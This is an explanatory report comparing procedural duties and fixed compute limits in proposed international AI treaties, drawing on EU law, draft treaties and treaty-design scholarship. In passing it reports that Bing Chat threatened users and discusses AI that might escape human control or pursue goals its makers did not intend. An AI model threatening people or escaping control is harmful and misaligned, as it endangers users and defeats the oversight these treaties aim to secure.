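# Procedural duties or fixed limits in early international AI agreements

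## What procedural and substantive obligations are, and why early rules may be mistaken

An international agreement on artificial intelligence can impose procedural or substantive obligations. A procedural obligation requires a state to take a step, such as reporting, notifying, consulting or assessing, but leaves open what the state may do afterwards. A substantive obligation sets what the state may or may not do, such as a cap, a ban or a required level of safety. Governments have so far agreed on few obligations of either kind. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response to AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. It cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred had joined none. People who want such obligations disagree about which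 kind should come first.

### One concern written three ways

Suppose governments worry about very large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of floating-point (arithmetic) operations it takes. Larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. An agreement could deal with the worry in any of these clauses:

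- A duty to notify: each state tells the others about any run above 10^25 FLOP before the run starts.
- A duty to assess: each state studies the likely harms of any run above 10^25 FLOP, and shares the study, before the run starts.
- A ban: no state carries out or permits a run above 10^25 FLOP.

All three rules use the same number and cover the same training runs. They differ in what they require of a state that has already decided to train the model. Under the duty to notify, the state can go ahead once it has sent a message. Under the duty to assess, it must commission a study, but it can train the model without reading it. Only the ban makes the training itself a breach of the agreement.

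Versions of these clauses already exist, in force or in draft. Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for the most capable class. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. This duty binds companies under EU law, not states under a treaty, but it has the same structure.

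Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine all three ideas in one draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Under their draft, states report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal apart from specific exemptions. The European duty to notify therefore begins at a thousand times their reporting threshold and ten times their threshold for a ban. The two texts have different purposes, and Scher and colleagues deliberately set their numbers low, but a thousandfold gap between the reporting thresholds still suggests how unsettled these numbers are.

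International lawyers used the distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. Brunnée, in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, gives the duty to prevent serious environmental harm across a border as an example of a substantive rule. Her procedural examples are duties to notify, warn, inform and consult, and to carry out impact assessments. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, draw nearly the same line for AI developers. In their terms, substantive regulation limits what developers do with their systems and "process" regulation limits how they do it. They compare this with food law, where a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. (They go on to argue that thin evidence may justify delay for substantive rules but is a reason to pass process rules now.)

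Whether a rule concerns how developers work is a slightly loose test of whether it is procedural. A rule that developers must guard a model's files to a given standard concerns how they work, but it is substantive because it requires a level of safety. A developer who falls below that level breaks the law by continuing to operate. A rule that developers must document whatever security they have is procedural, and that is all Casper and colleagues ask for on this point.

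### Two other distinctions

Procedural duties and limits can each be binding or voluntary, though people often take "procedural" to mean "voluntary". Someone who wants procedural duties first may want them to be fully binding. The European duty to notify is procedural and binding, whereas *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that developers often report voluntarily to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Among limits, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty legally capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but a summit declaration that nobody should train models above some size would have no legal force.

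The other distinction is between obligations of conduct, which require a proper effort, and obligations of result, which require an outcome. International lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the care that an obligation of conduct demands. In climate law, A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* classes a duty to co-operate in developing cleaner technology as an obligation of conduct and a duty to adopt national climate policies as an obligation of result.

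The distinction between procedural and substantive obligations is different from the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A duty to file a report by 1 March is procedural, but it is also a duty of result, because only filing the report on time satisfies it. The duty to prevent cross-border harm is substantive, but Brunnée explains that it requires only diligent measures, not success. She adds that skipping an impact assessment can itself amount to a lack of diligence. A procedural lapse can therefore also breach the substantive duty, although judges have disagreed about when.

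A duty's weight also can't be judged by whether it is called procedural or substantive. The International Court of Justice, which advises the United Nations and settles disputes between states, discussed a similar distinction, between obligations of conduct and obligations of result, in its July 2025 opinion on climate change. In the text circulated by the United Nations, the court called the distinction useful but not impermeable, and rejected the idea that one type is automatically more onerous. Much the same is true of procedure and substance. The report that Scher and colleagues would require includes all the training code and data, and a developer with no plans for an enormous training run might well prefer a high cap on the size of runs to filing that report.

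### Hard cases

Any duty to report large training runs must define "large" with a fixed number. The duty remains procedural, since a state may still go ahead with a run above that number. But whoever picks the number can get it wrong. Casper and colleagues regard the harm from such an error as practically negligible, because at worst some companies do paperwork that regulators never meant them to do. That is fair if the number is too low. If it is too high, runs that matter go unreported, and regulators cannot tell from the reports they receive that any are missing.

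The compute threshold also goes out of date because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data quickly raise what a developer can get from a given amount of computation. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the 10^25 presumption as "currently under review". A purely procedural agreement therefore also has a revision problem, though probably a smaller one than a ban has.

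Assessments raise a different difficulty, because their classification depends on whether anyone may refuse permission once the assessment is complete. If nobody may, the duty is procedural. If the developer needs a pass before training or release, the assessment works as a limit, whatever the drafters call it, and the content of that limit is decided later, case by case. The draft by Scher and colleagues creates such a limit, because inspectors from either country may withhold approval. A duty meant to shape decisions can also become merely procedural. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, recalls that reformers wanted environmental impact assessment to guide collective decisions about risk in advance. In his account, it has rarely done so and has often "degraded into largely procedural requirements".

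Trigger clauses bring a stricter duty into force when a stated event or finding occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends one under which safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a rule applies). If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, states would have to ensure that development paused. Until then, states would owe only audits and reports. It is more useful to ask what triggers such a clause and who can block it than whether it is "really" procedural.

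The draft by Scher and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Its technical body may order a run to pause if monitoring finds worrying abilities or behaviour. But each member of the governing council, at first only the United States and China, may veto the technical body's decisions. Read together, these articles let a single member prevent a run from starting, or keep one going after the technical body has ordered it to pause.

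### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the hesitation about early limits goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, and his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, a society can still change its course easily, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes the book as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Parson explains that a young technology keeps changing, and that its effects only become evident once people use it at scale. By then, businesses and other groups have an interest in keeping it as it is.

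Chesterman gives an example of each error. He blames a 2001 moratorium for the United States falling behind in stem-cell research, and two decades of inaction for the current struggle over social media harms.

The dilemma does not by itself favour procedural duties over fixed limits, because it counts equally against setting a cap in ignorance and against waiting. Procedural duties are attractive because they might produce knowledge early, while change is still easy. But if governments collect reports for ten years and act on none of them, they will have better records and still face the difficulty of making changes late.

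Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, points out. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised keeping options open and preferring decisions with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Where nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake would waste less. He had technologies such as nuclear power stations in mind, but his advice extends naturally to rules, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes that extension for AI. It recommends treating AI policies as provisional and building in ways to revise or reverse them, because early interventions can lock systems into paths that later regulation struggles to correct.

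Societies have often done better than the dilemma in its starkest form would predict. Parson points to forty years of considerable success with environmental and safety risks in rich democracies. Cars, for example, were cleaned up after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. He thinks this worked partly because new products caused harm in familiar ways, since a new engine still emits known pollutants. It also depended on nature being resilient enough to avoid sudden or irreversible collapse. Among the risks that societies have managed less well, he lists those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI. Scher and colleagues fear that AI could cause irreversible harm, and the record on car exhausts offers little reassurance to anyone who shares that fear.

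### Why a mistaken treaty rule is costly

A treaty that turns out badly is harder to fix than a national law, which a legislature can repeal. A state usually signs a treaty first and becomes bound later, when it formally consents through ratification, often after a vote in parliament. States bound by a treaty are called its parties. Many treaties set up a conference of the parties, a regular meeting that oversees the treaty and takes decisions under it. These meetings often work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no party objects, so one unwilling state can hold up a correction that all the others want. An amendment that needs ratification normally binds only the states that accept it, so some parties may be under the old rule and others under the new one for years.

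Leaving a treaty is not simple either. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews the default rules in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Unless a treaty provides its own way out, ending it takes the consent of all the parties. If it has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow that or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state may plead changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finding out that a cap was badly chosen would not obviously qualify. Finke also surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that they deal mainly with withdrawal by individual states and that none has criteria for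 ending the whole treaty.

An AI cap in such a treaty may be too low, in which case states give up benefits for nothing and have a growing reason to cheat or leave. It may be too high and permit what it was meant to prevent, or it may measure the wrong quantity. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, and cap computation only because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They accept that the agreement would probably need an update if a new method needed far fewer chips. Their draft lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds at once where delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Either power could refuse approval, so a state that profits from a mistaken number could keep it in place.

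Treaty drafters can make treaties easier to change. They can put lists and technical figures in an annex, an attachment that parties can often amend more quickly than the main text. They can also begin with a framework convention, which sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leave the details to protocols, later agreements that states ratify separately. The UN climate convention of the 1990s follows this pattern, with a conference of the parties that adopts protocols. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, is also a framework convention, at least in name.

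All of these devices can also be used for substantive obligations. An annex can contain a cap as easily as a reporting form, and nothing in the Vienna Convention makes a duty to notify easier to amend than a ban. Two empirical questions remain. The first is whether procedural duties stay revisable in practice once states have built offices and habits around them. The second is whether they restrain conduct, since a state can carry out every one of them and still go ahead with the activity.

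## The proposals for procedure first and for limits first

The argument that the first AI agreements should consist mainly of procedural duties depends on five premises. Most of them come from Casper and colleagues, who wrote about national regulation, and the rest come from writers on treaties.

1. Nobody yet knows the right limits. Casper and colleagues accept limited scientific understanding as a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. The treaty proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares would start regulating training runs anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Technical work on measuring AI development bears on how long this ignorance will last.
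2. A mistaken procedural duty costs less than a mistaken limit. Casper and colleagues say so of paperwork. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, add that a specific treaty drafted in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because states find multilateral treaties so hard to amend. The relevant evidence is the theory of treaty design and the American record with environmental review, where procedural duties have had costs of their own.
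3. Procedures produce the missing evidence. This is the central claim of Casper and colleagues. Between states, it depends on how often governments file the reports they owe and whether anyone can check them.
4. Procedures restrain conduct in the meantime. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take more care if outsiders can read their documents. Court rulings, studies of disclosure laws and environmental review all bear on this.
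5. Limits can still follow in time. Villalobos and Maas see a two-stage process as a way to get better-informed protocols, though they worry about the wait. The histories of earlier treaties, and of the expert committees that add items to treaty lists, are the best evidence here.

If procedures produce evidence with little effort, that is a reason to adopt them but not to leave out limits, since one treaty can contain both. The case for leaving limits out is that nobody knows what they should be and that getting them wrong would have serious consequences. Even then, waiting is safe only if procedures restrain developers in the meantime and the limits take effect before the harm occurs.

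### Casper and colleagues on acting without evidence

Casper and colleagues argue for passing process rules now, and they begin with problems in the existing evidence, much of which developers hold and release selectively. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot for browsing the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. Researchers also tend to neglect harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record so far can obscure the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

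A government that waits for better evidence before imposing any duty may therefore be waiting for something that nobody has to produce. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation. (That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular AI limit is wise.)

They list 15 objectives for governments. Nine are duties to document or report. Developers would register their most advanced systems, describe their scale and intended uses, assess their risks, have an independent party assess them as well, and set out plans for reducing them. They would also report on how people use the systems after release, and document their security, their computing resources and their shutdown procedures. The other six objectives are:

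- a government institute to study AI risks
- access to the documents, in full for regulators and with redactions for the public
- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers
- labels on AI-generated content
- protection for whistleblowers
- reports of serious incidents.

None of these requirements would stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and some demand very little. For example, a developer must document whether it has a procedure for switching its systems off, but a developer without one complies by documenting that it has none.

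Casper and colleagues expect the restraint to come from what happens to the documents afterwards. At present, companies have a reason not to put dangers in writing. The paper quotes legal advice that an engineer's email about a possible flaw may later implicate the company in court. If the law requires a written risk assessment, the document has to exist, and courts and the public can compare it with what other developers did. A developer who expects that comparison has a reason to do better work before writing anything. They call this the "7D effect", short for the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". ("Discoverable" here means that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see it.)

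The mechanism is plausible, but none of the seven governments surveyed in February 2025 (Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US) had all of it. The EU had adopted 14 of the 15 objectives at least in part. It had not given courts the power to compare documents, and neither had the other six.

Casper and colleagues also address the objection that the duties would burden developers. They argue that process rules are usually far lighter than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments. This is a fair reply for the largest companies, but the burden would be greater for a smaller developer that has made no such commitments.

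The other objection is that reports could lead to liability and limits. They agree that this could happen, but only because the information had persuaded policymakers, and they think it would be very precarious to argue that a democratic society needs protection from information about what it consumes. This argument is convincing when a democracy regulates its own companies. However, it leaves the timing open, since the information might persuade policymakers next year or never.

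### What changes between states

Casper and colleagues say very little about international arrangements, except that a coalition of countries could set up the research institute. Several of their premises are weaker when the parties are states.

The biggest change under a treaty is who can impose the limit. When a company's reports alarm a national regulator, the legislature can limit the company without its consent, but under a treaty the state whose reports cause alarm usually has to consent to any limit that follows. Reports are therefore much less certain to lead to limits, and a government that fears limits has a reason to report as little as it can. The 7D effect also cannot carry over intact, because no international court routinely makes governments hand over their files on secret projects.

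Mistakes may also do more harm in an international agreement than in domestic law, where an unnecessary registration duty produces unnecessary paperwork. An unnecessary duty to tell rivals about training runs could reveal how far ahead a country is or where its data centres are, and repealing the duty the next year would not undo that harm.

Reports might also be more useful between states than within one. Scher and colleagues suggest that notifications and regular contact could keep one power from mistaking the other's rapid AI progress for a sign of imminent aggression, a use that a company's report to its own regulator does not have.

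### Talking without signing

Some writers on US-China relations want governments to exchange information without being obliged to. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, and their governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Two months later, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposed regular meetings between technical experts from both governments. The meetings would cover three subjects, which are AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could wreck critical infrastructure. The experts would compare how they test models before release and how they reduce these risks, and might contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened.

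MacCarthy and Schonander insist that this should not be a negotiation. Neither side would make its precautions depend on the other's. They accept that red lines and restrictions on release might come up once the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust, but they say the talks should not aim at a binding treaty or even at shared norms. They argue partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements with modest constraints on American AI and some on China's, and partly against the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes the two governments will define red lines in areas such as cyber operations and biosecurity.

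This keeps the sequence of the procedure-first argument but drops the obligations, so neither government would break a promise by withholding a report from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander take as their model a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each leader already favoured that restraint for his own reasons. Talks like these can spread precautions that both governments want anyway. They can do much less where each government would hold back only if the other did, which is the situation that people who fear an AI race have in mind.

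The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and opposes signing binding constraints on principle. The institute, an American think tank, welcomes a dialogue, voluntary norms and channels for managing crises, but fears that talks will drift into binding constraints. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers accepted limits on the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, while the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention but secretly built an enormous weapons programme. The institute expects both problems with AI, because it sees no equivalent of naval tonnage to count and thinks a research programme that broke the rules would look just like one that followed them.

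McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reach the same conclusion, though Thierer works at R Street, so the two sources are not independent. They think checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and code, which competing states are very unlikely to grant. They also want to protect America's lead, and expect rivals to use any limit on American companies to catch up. Like R Street, they still call dialogue wise.

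These are serious objections to limits that nobody can verify. But R Street's technical point is about counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, while most of the treaty proposals would count computation and the chips that supply it. Whether inspectors could count these reliably is a question for the technical work on verification.

R Street's worry also applies to procedural duties, because it wants negotiators to avoid all binding commitments and verifiable metrics. This is the slippery slope objection again, but the reply from Casper and colleagues doesn't work here, because they defended a society's access to information about its own companies and this information would go to a rival government.

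### The case for limits first

Scher and colleagues also cite the Washington Naval Treaty, as a precedent in favour of caps. It made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, so states have accepted a ceiling below what they already had. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise sets a ceiling for AI below existing levels.

Like the procedure-first argument, the case for limits first starts from uncertainty about how large a training run would have to be to produce a catastrophically dangerous model. Its advocates draw the opposite conclusion, that the limit should be set low without waiting for evidence, because the decisive evidence might be the dangerous model itself. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it and for what, as well as who trains the next one, which requires more intrusive checks. Delay also lets AI chips spread to more places and gives governments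 time to build secret data centres.

On this view, by contrast, setting no cap is a worse mistake than setting one too low. If a cap is too low, the world loses some years of benefits, but states can raise it. If a missing cap lets someone build an AI that escapes human control, nobody can correct the mistake. How persuasive this argument is depends mostly on how likely one thinks that outcome is. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and Scher and colleagues consider even that risk intolerable. They admit that their plan would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would see those as large sacrifices for very little benefit.

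The draft would limit much more than the size of training runs:

| Activity | What the draft would allow |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Nothing above 10^24 FLOP; from 10^22 to 10^24, only approved runs that use listed techniques; no oversight below that |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Nothing above 10^23 FLOP |
| Holding AI chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in declared, monitored facilities |
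| Research | No prohibited work, and monitoring of other restricted work, on much better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites, or on better AI chips |
| Running existing models, and research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis | Generally free to continue, with monitoring of large chip clusters |

The technical body could also make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as training self-driving cars.

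The draft sets a separate limit on further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the files of many of these models, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could still stop anyone from improving them much. The chip rule supports the cap on training. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to reach 10^24.

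Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps as practical because they avoid disputes over what vaguer terms mean, and because computation is fairly easy to define and measure. Their cap would have made DeepSeek-V3 illegal. That Chinese model was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The cap is that low partly to allow for improvements in methods.

Those improvements are also why the draft includes a list of permitted techniques. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, developers could stay under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP and still train models that would have needed about 240 times as much computation when the cap was set. So the draft restricts research on better methods, and inspectors check that the code for every run above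 10^22 FLOP uses only techniques on the list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no way to avoid them here.

Scher and colleagues concede that no government is ready to sign such an agreement, so their appendix sketches how states might get there. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and sharing information, then make annual confidential disclosures and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate the ban. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path, not a recommendation, and the first stage does contain one limit, a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Still, the most detailed limits-first proposal reaches its main limits through procedures. The stages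 have no dates, and nothing obliges either country to move from one to the next. The proposal is therefore open to the objection that procedures delay limits until it is too late, which is close to its own reason for not waiting.

### A limit that depends on a finding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty built around the trigger clause described earlier. From the start, states would accept a duty to pause, without knowing which models it would stop. Safety institutes would set the compute threshold and could revise it. They or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold several times during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one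 used. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and unlike some rival plans, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

Many of the institutes' results will be inconclusive. The review describes evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as an immature science, and quotes the UK's institute as saying in 2024 that these tests could not certify a system as safe. The proposal is unclear about what should happen when a result is inconclusive. It says the institutes "should be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which suggests that work should stop if they are unsure. But the trigger for a pause is a finding of unacceptable risk, which suggests that work could continue until they make one. A government deciding whether to sign would want to know which reading applies, because with the tests available, the first could amount to something near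 a ban, while the second might rarely stop anyone.

### Framework conventions that contain limits

Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention that covers most international questions about AI, with vague commitments where states disagree and detailed obligations where they already agree. For reasons close to the procedure-first argument, they would leave some things vague, because it is uncertain what AI will be able to do and keeping options open is valuable. But they doubt that everything can safely be left vague, since AI might do harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair. They also warn that governments may treat a minimum duty as the most they need to do, and that protocols can take many years.

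They include some protection against this in the design. The convention would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates. An international body would verify compliance from the beginning. If states refused a full verification system, the convention could start with a basic one, which the conference of the parties might strengthen without a new protocol. States that complied could gain access to markets or to the benefits of AI. A duty to negotiate by a given date is still procedural, and a state can attend every session without agreeing to anything.

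The hybrid also depends on states already agreeing on something specific. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that some types or uses of AI should be off limits. From there they suggest red lines against highly advanced systems that could plan over long periods, might have goals their makers did not intend, or would be very easy to misuse. These red lines go much further than the resolutions. Casper and colleagues describe developers as racing to build more "agentic" systems, which act with more independence. Much of the usefulness of such systems comes from planning ahead. A state could therefore vote for trustworthy AI without intending to forbid its companies' main line of work.

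Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would keep the convention itself thin so that states could sign it quickly. It would contain aims, principles and a conference of the parties. Nine possible protocols would follow, on subjects from sharing the economic gains to military AI and concentrations of power. The one on public safety would be an early priority, and it is where the limits are. It would sort AI systems into four levels of risk:

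- Negligible: no internationally coordinated restrictions.
- Manageable: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common international standards.
- Tolerable: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable: nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist.

These tiers limit risk directly, whereas Scher and colleagues limit computation as a proxy for risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues like this approach because it separates the political question of how much risk people will accept from the technical question of how risky a given system is. They compare it with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance for a reactor, but an estimate for an advanced AI model would have to come from the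 immature tests that are also a problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, and a government that disliked the result could dispute the tier.

Because the limits are in a protocol, states would sign up to them separately from the convention. Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that a core group might adopt the safety protocol before others, though they say it must eventually apply to everyone. Until then, a country could join the convention, take part in its meetings, and keep building systems that the protocol forbids.

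## What theories of treaty design predict

Scholars of treaty design would expect some countries to join a framework convention but stay out of its safety protocol, because the features that make a treaty effective also discourage states from signing it. A treaty's effectiveness depends on its legal force, its depth (how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done), its monitoring and the number of states that take part, and states that accept more of one tend to want less of another. A procedure-first agreement usually gives up depth in the hope of getting more of the other three.

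### Legal force, depth, participation and monitoring

*The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, divides legal force into obligation (whether a rule binds states), precision (how exactly it defines what they must do) and delegation (how much authority states give to courts or other third parties). A reporting duty can be binding and exact, and so hard law on the first two counts, but soft on delegation because nobody has the authority to decide whether the reports are true.

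Guzman (2003) points out that a formal treaty, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring each increase the penalty for breaking an agreement, which makes promises more believable. Governments often leave these features out, partly because softer commitments are quicker to agree and intrude less on sovereignty. Another reason is that a violator's loss of reputation is not a gain for anyone else, so heavier penalties leave the parties worse off as a group each time someone breaks the rule. States can accept that risk if they are confident of keeping their promises. Almost any government can be confident of sending a notice on time, but far fewer could be confident today that they will still want to obey a particular compute cap in five years.

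Agreements that include more states tend to demand less of them. *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of legal and political research, describes pressure to adopt terms that suit the most intransigent or risk-averse states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suggest admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, so that the members can set and enforce stricter ones. They say they do not know whether states must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including everyone. The choice may be easier for AI than for climate change, since few countries can carry out the largest training runs, although a small group would still need a way to stop developers from moving to countries outside the agreement.

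Treaties vary greatly in how they monitor compliance. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, uses a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations to study how states learn whether others are keeping their promises. Some agreements set up intrusive systems, while others rely on self-reporting, which is often unreliable. They also differ in whether private parties can make claims about a state's performance, or only governments or a central body. Who can make claims could matter a lot for AI, because a company's engineers may know about a training run long before any foreign ministry does.

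A government that catches a rival cheating may also prefer to keep quiet, since publishing the evidence could expose a spy or show what its satellites can see. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson treat these "disclosure dilemmas" as a separate obstacle to cooperation and argue that international organisations can reduce them.

Uncertainty is the main argument for leaving limits out of early agreements, but states can also respond to it by making the limits temporary. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that states may refuse to commit if they expect events to change what they gain, and that greater uncertainty makes them more likely to give an agreement a fixed end date. A three-year compute cap would lapse unless the parties renewed it, so a single state could not prolong a badly set cap, though it could also block the renewal of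 a good one. Escape clauses, which let a state suspend a duty for a while, look riskier still for AI, because a few months' suspension might give a state enough time to train the model that the cap was meant to prevent.

States have quicker ways to adapt a treaty than formal amendment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give the example of the International Monetary Fund, whose board interpreted the Fund's founding agreement to settle whether loans could carry economic conditions. They also warn that precise wording creates loopholes and so needs continual revision. A detailed definition of a training run would probably have the same problem.

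### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign. They think this assumption cannot be tested, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give two reasons for making it. Officials have little time to recalculate whether each rule serves their state's interests, so they follow the rules by default. States also help write the treaties they join, and usually end up with duties they can tolerate. Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fall short, the cause is more often vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the slowness of social and economic change than a decision to cheat.

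On this view, countries that fail to report should get help rather than punishment. When about half the members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, had failed to report fully, a group of experts found that most of those countries were developing countries that could not comply without technical assistance. Reports should also improve compliance with other duties. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that the likelihood of being discovered deters a country from cheating even without sanctions, because it reduces the gain the country can expect.

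Chayes and Chayes admit that states have a disappointing record of filing reports. This does not worry them much, because reports are seldom central to what the parties agreed, so a missing one can be treated as a technical lapse. That reasoning would not apply to an AI agreement built mainly on procedural duties, because reports would be most of what the parties agreed.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it shows much, because states may choose treaties that they can keep without effort. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts and finds that orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals play as accurately as the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier pieces.

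They support this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent when they have no treaty. Each would gain in the short run by breaking a treaty, but the other could punish the breach by suspending cooperation. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut. Even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 per cent, but the general point is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment. AI could be a harder case than tariffs, because if a single illegal training run gave a state a lasting lead, its rivals might have no punishment left that could cancel the gain.

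The historical evidence in Downs and colleagues mostly fits the model. The SALT II agreement of 1979 cut American and Soviet missile launchers and bombers but would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, states also made it much harder for a government that lost a dispute to block the ruling. And between 1954 and 1978, legal limits on the oil that tankers discharged at sea had little success. Compliance became almost perfect under later rules that required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. (This case also gives some support to the other side, since a tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean.)

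Other cases, such as the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, fit less well. START cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system had disappeared, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They may well be right, but one could explain away nearly any deep, unenforced treaty by saying that its members had stopped wanting what it forbade.

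The two accounts make different predictions about reporting duties. If Chayes and Chayes are right, the states that fail to report will mostly be poor or short of staff, and assistance will help. If Downs and colleagues are right, states will report reliably as long as their reports have no consequences, but will become less candid once a truthful report could lead to a cap. Both could be right about different countries. But the United States and China have enough staff to report, so the account by Downs and colleagues seems more likely to apply to the two states that matter most for AI.

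### How procedures could restrain rival states

A duty to report or assess can restrain behavior only through how people respond to it. It could expose conduct to scrutiny, prompt reconsideration inside a government, support domestic lawsuits, allow problems to be detected earlier, or provide evidence for later limits.

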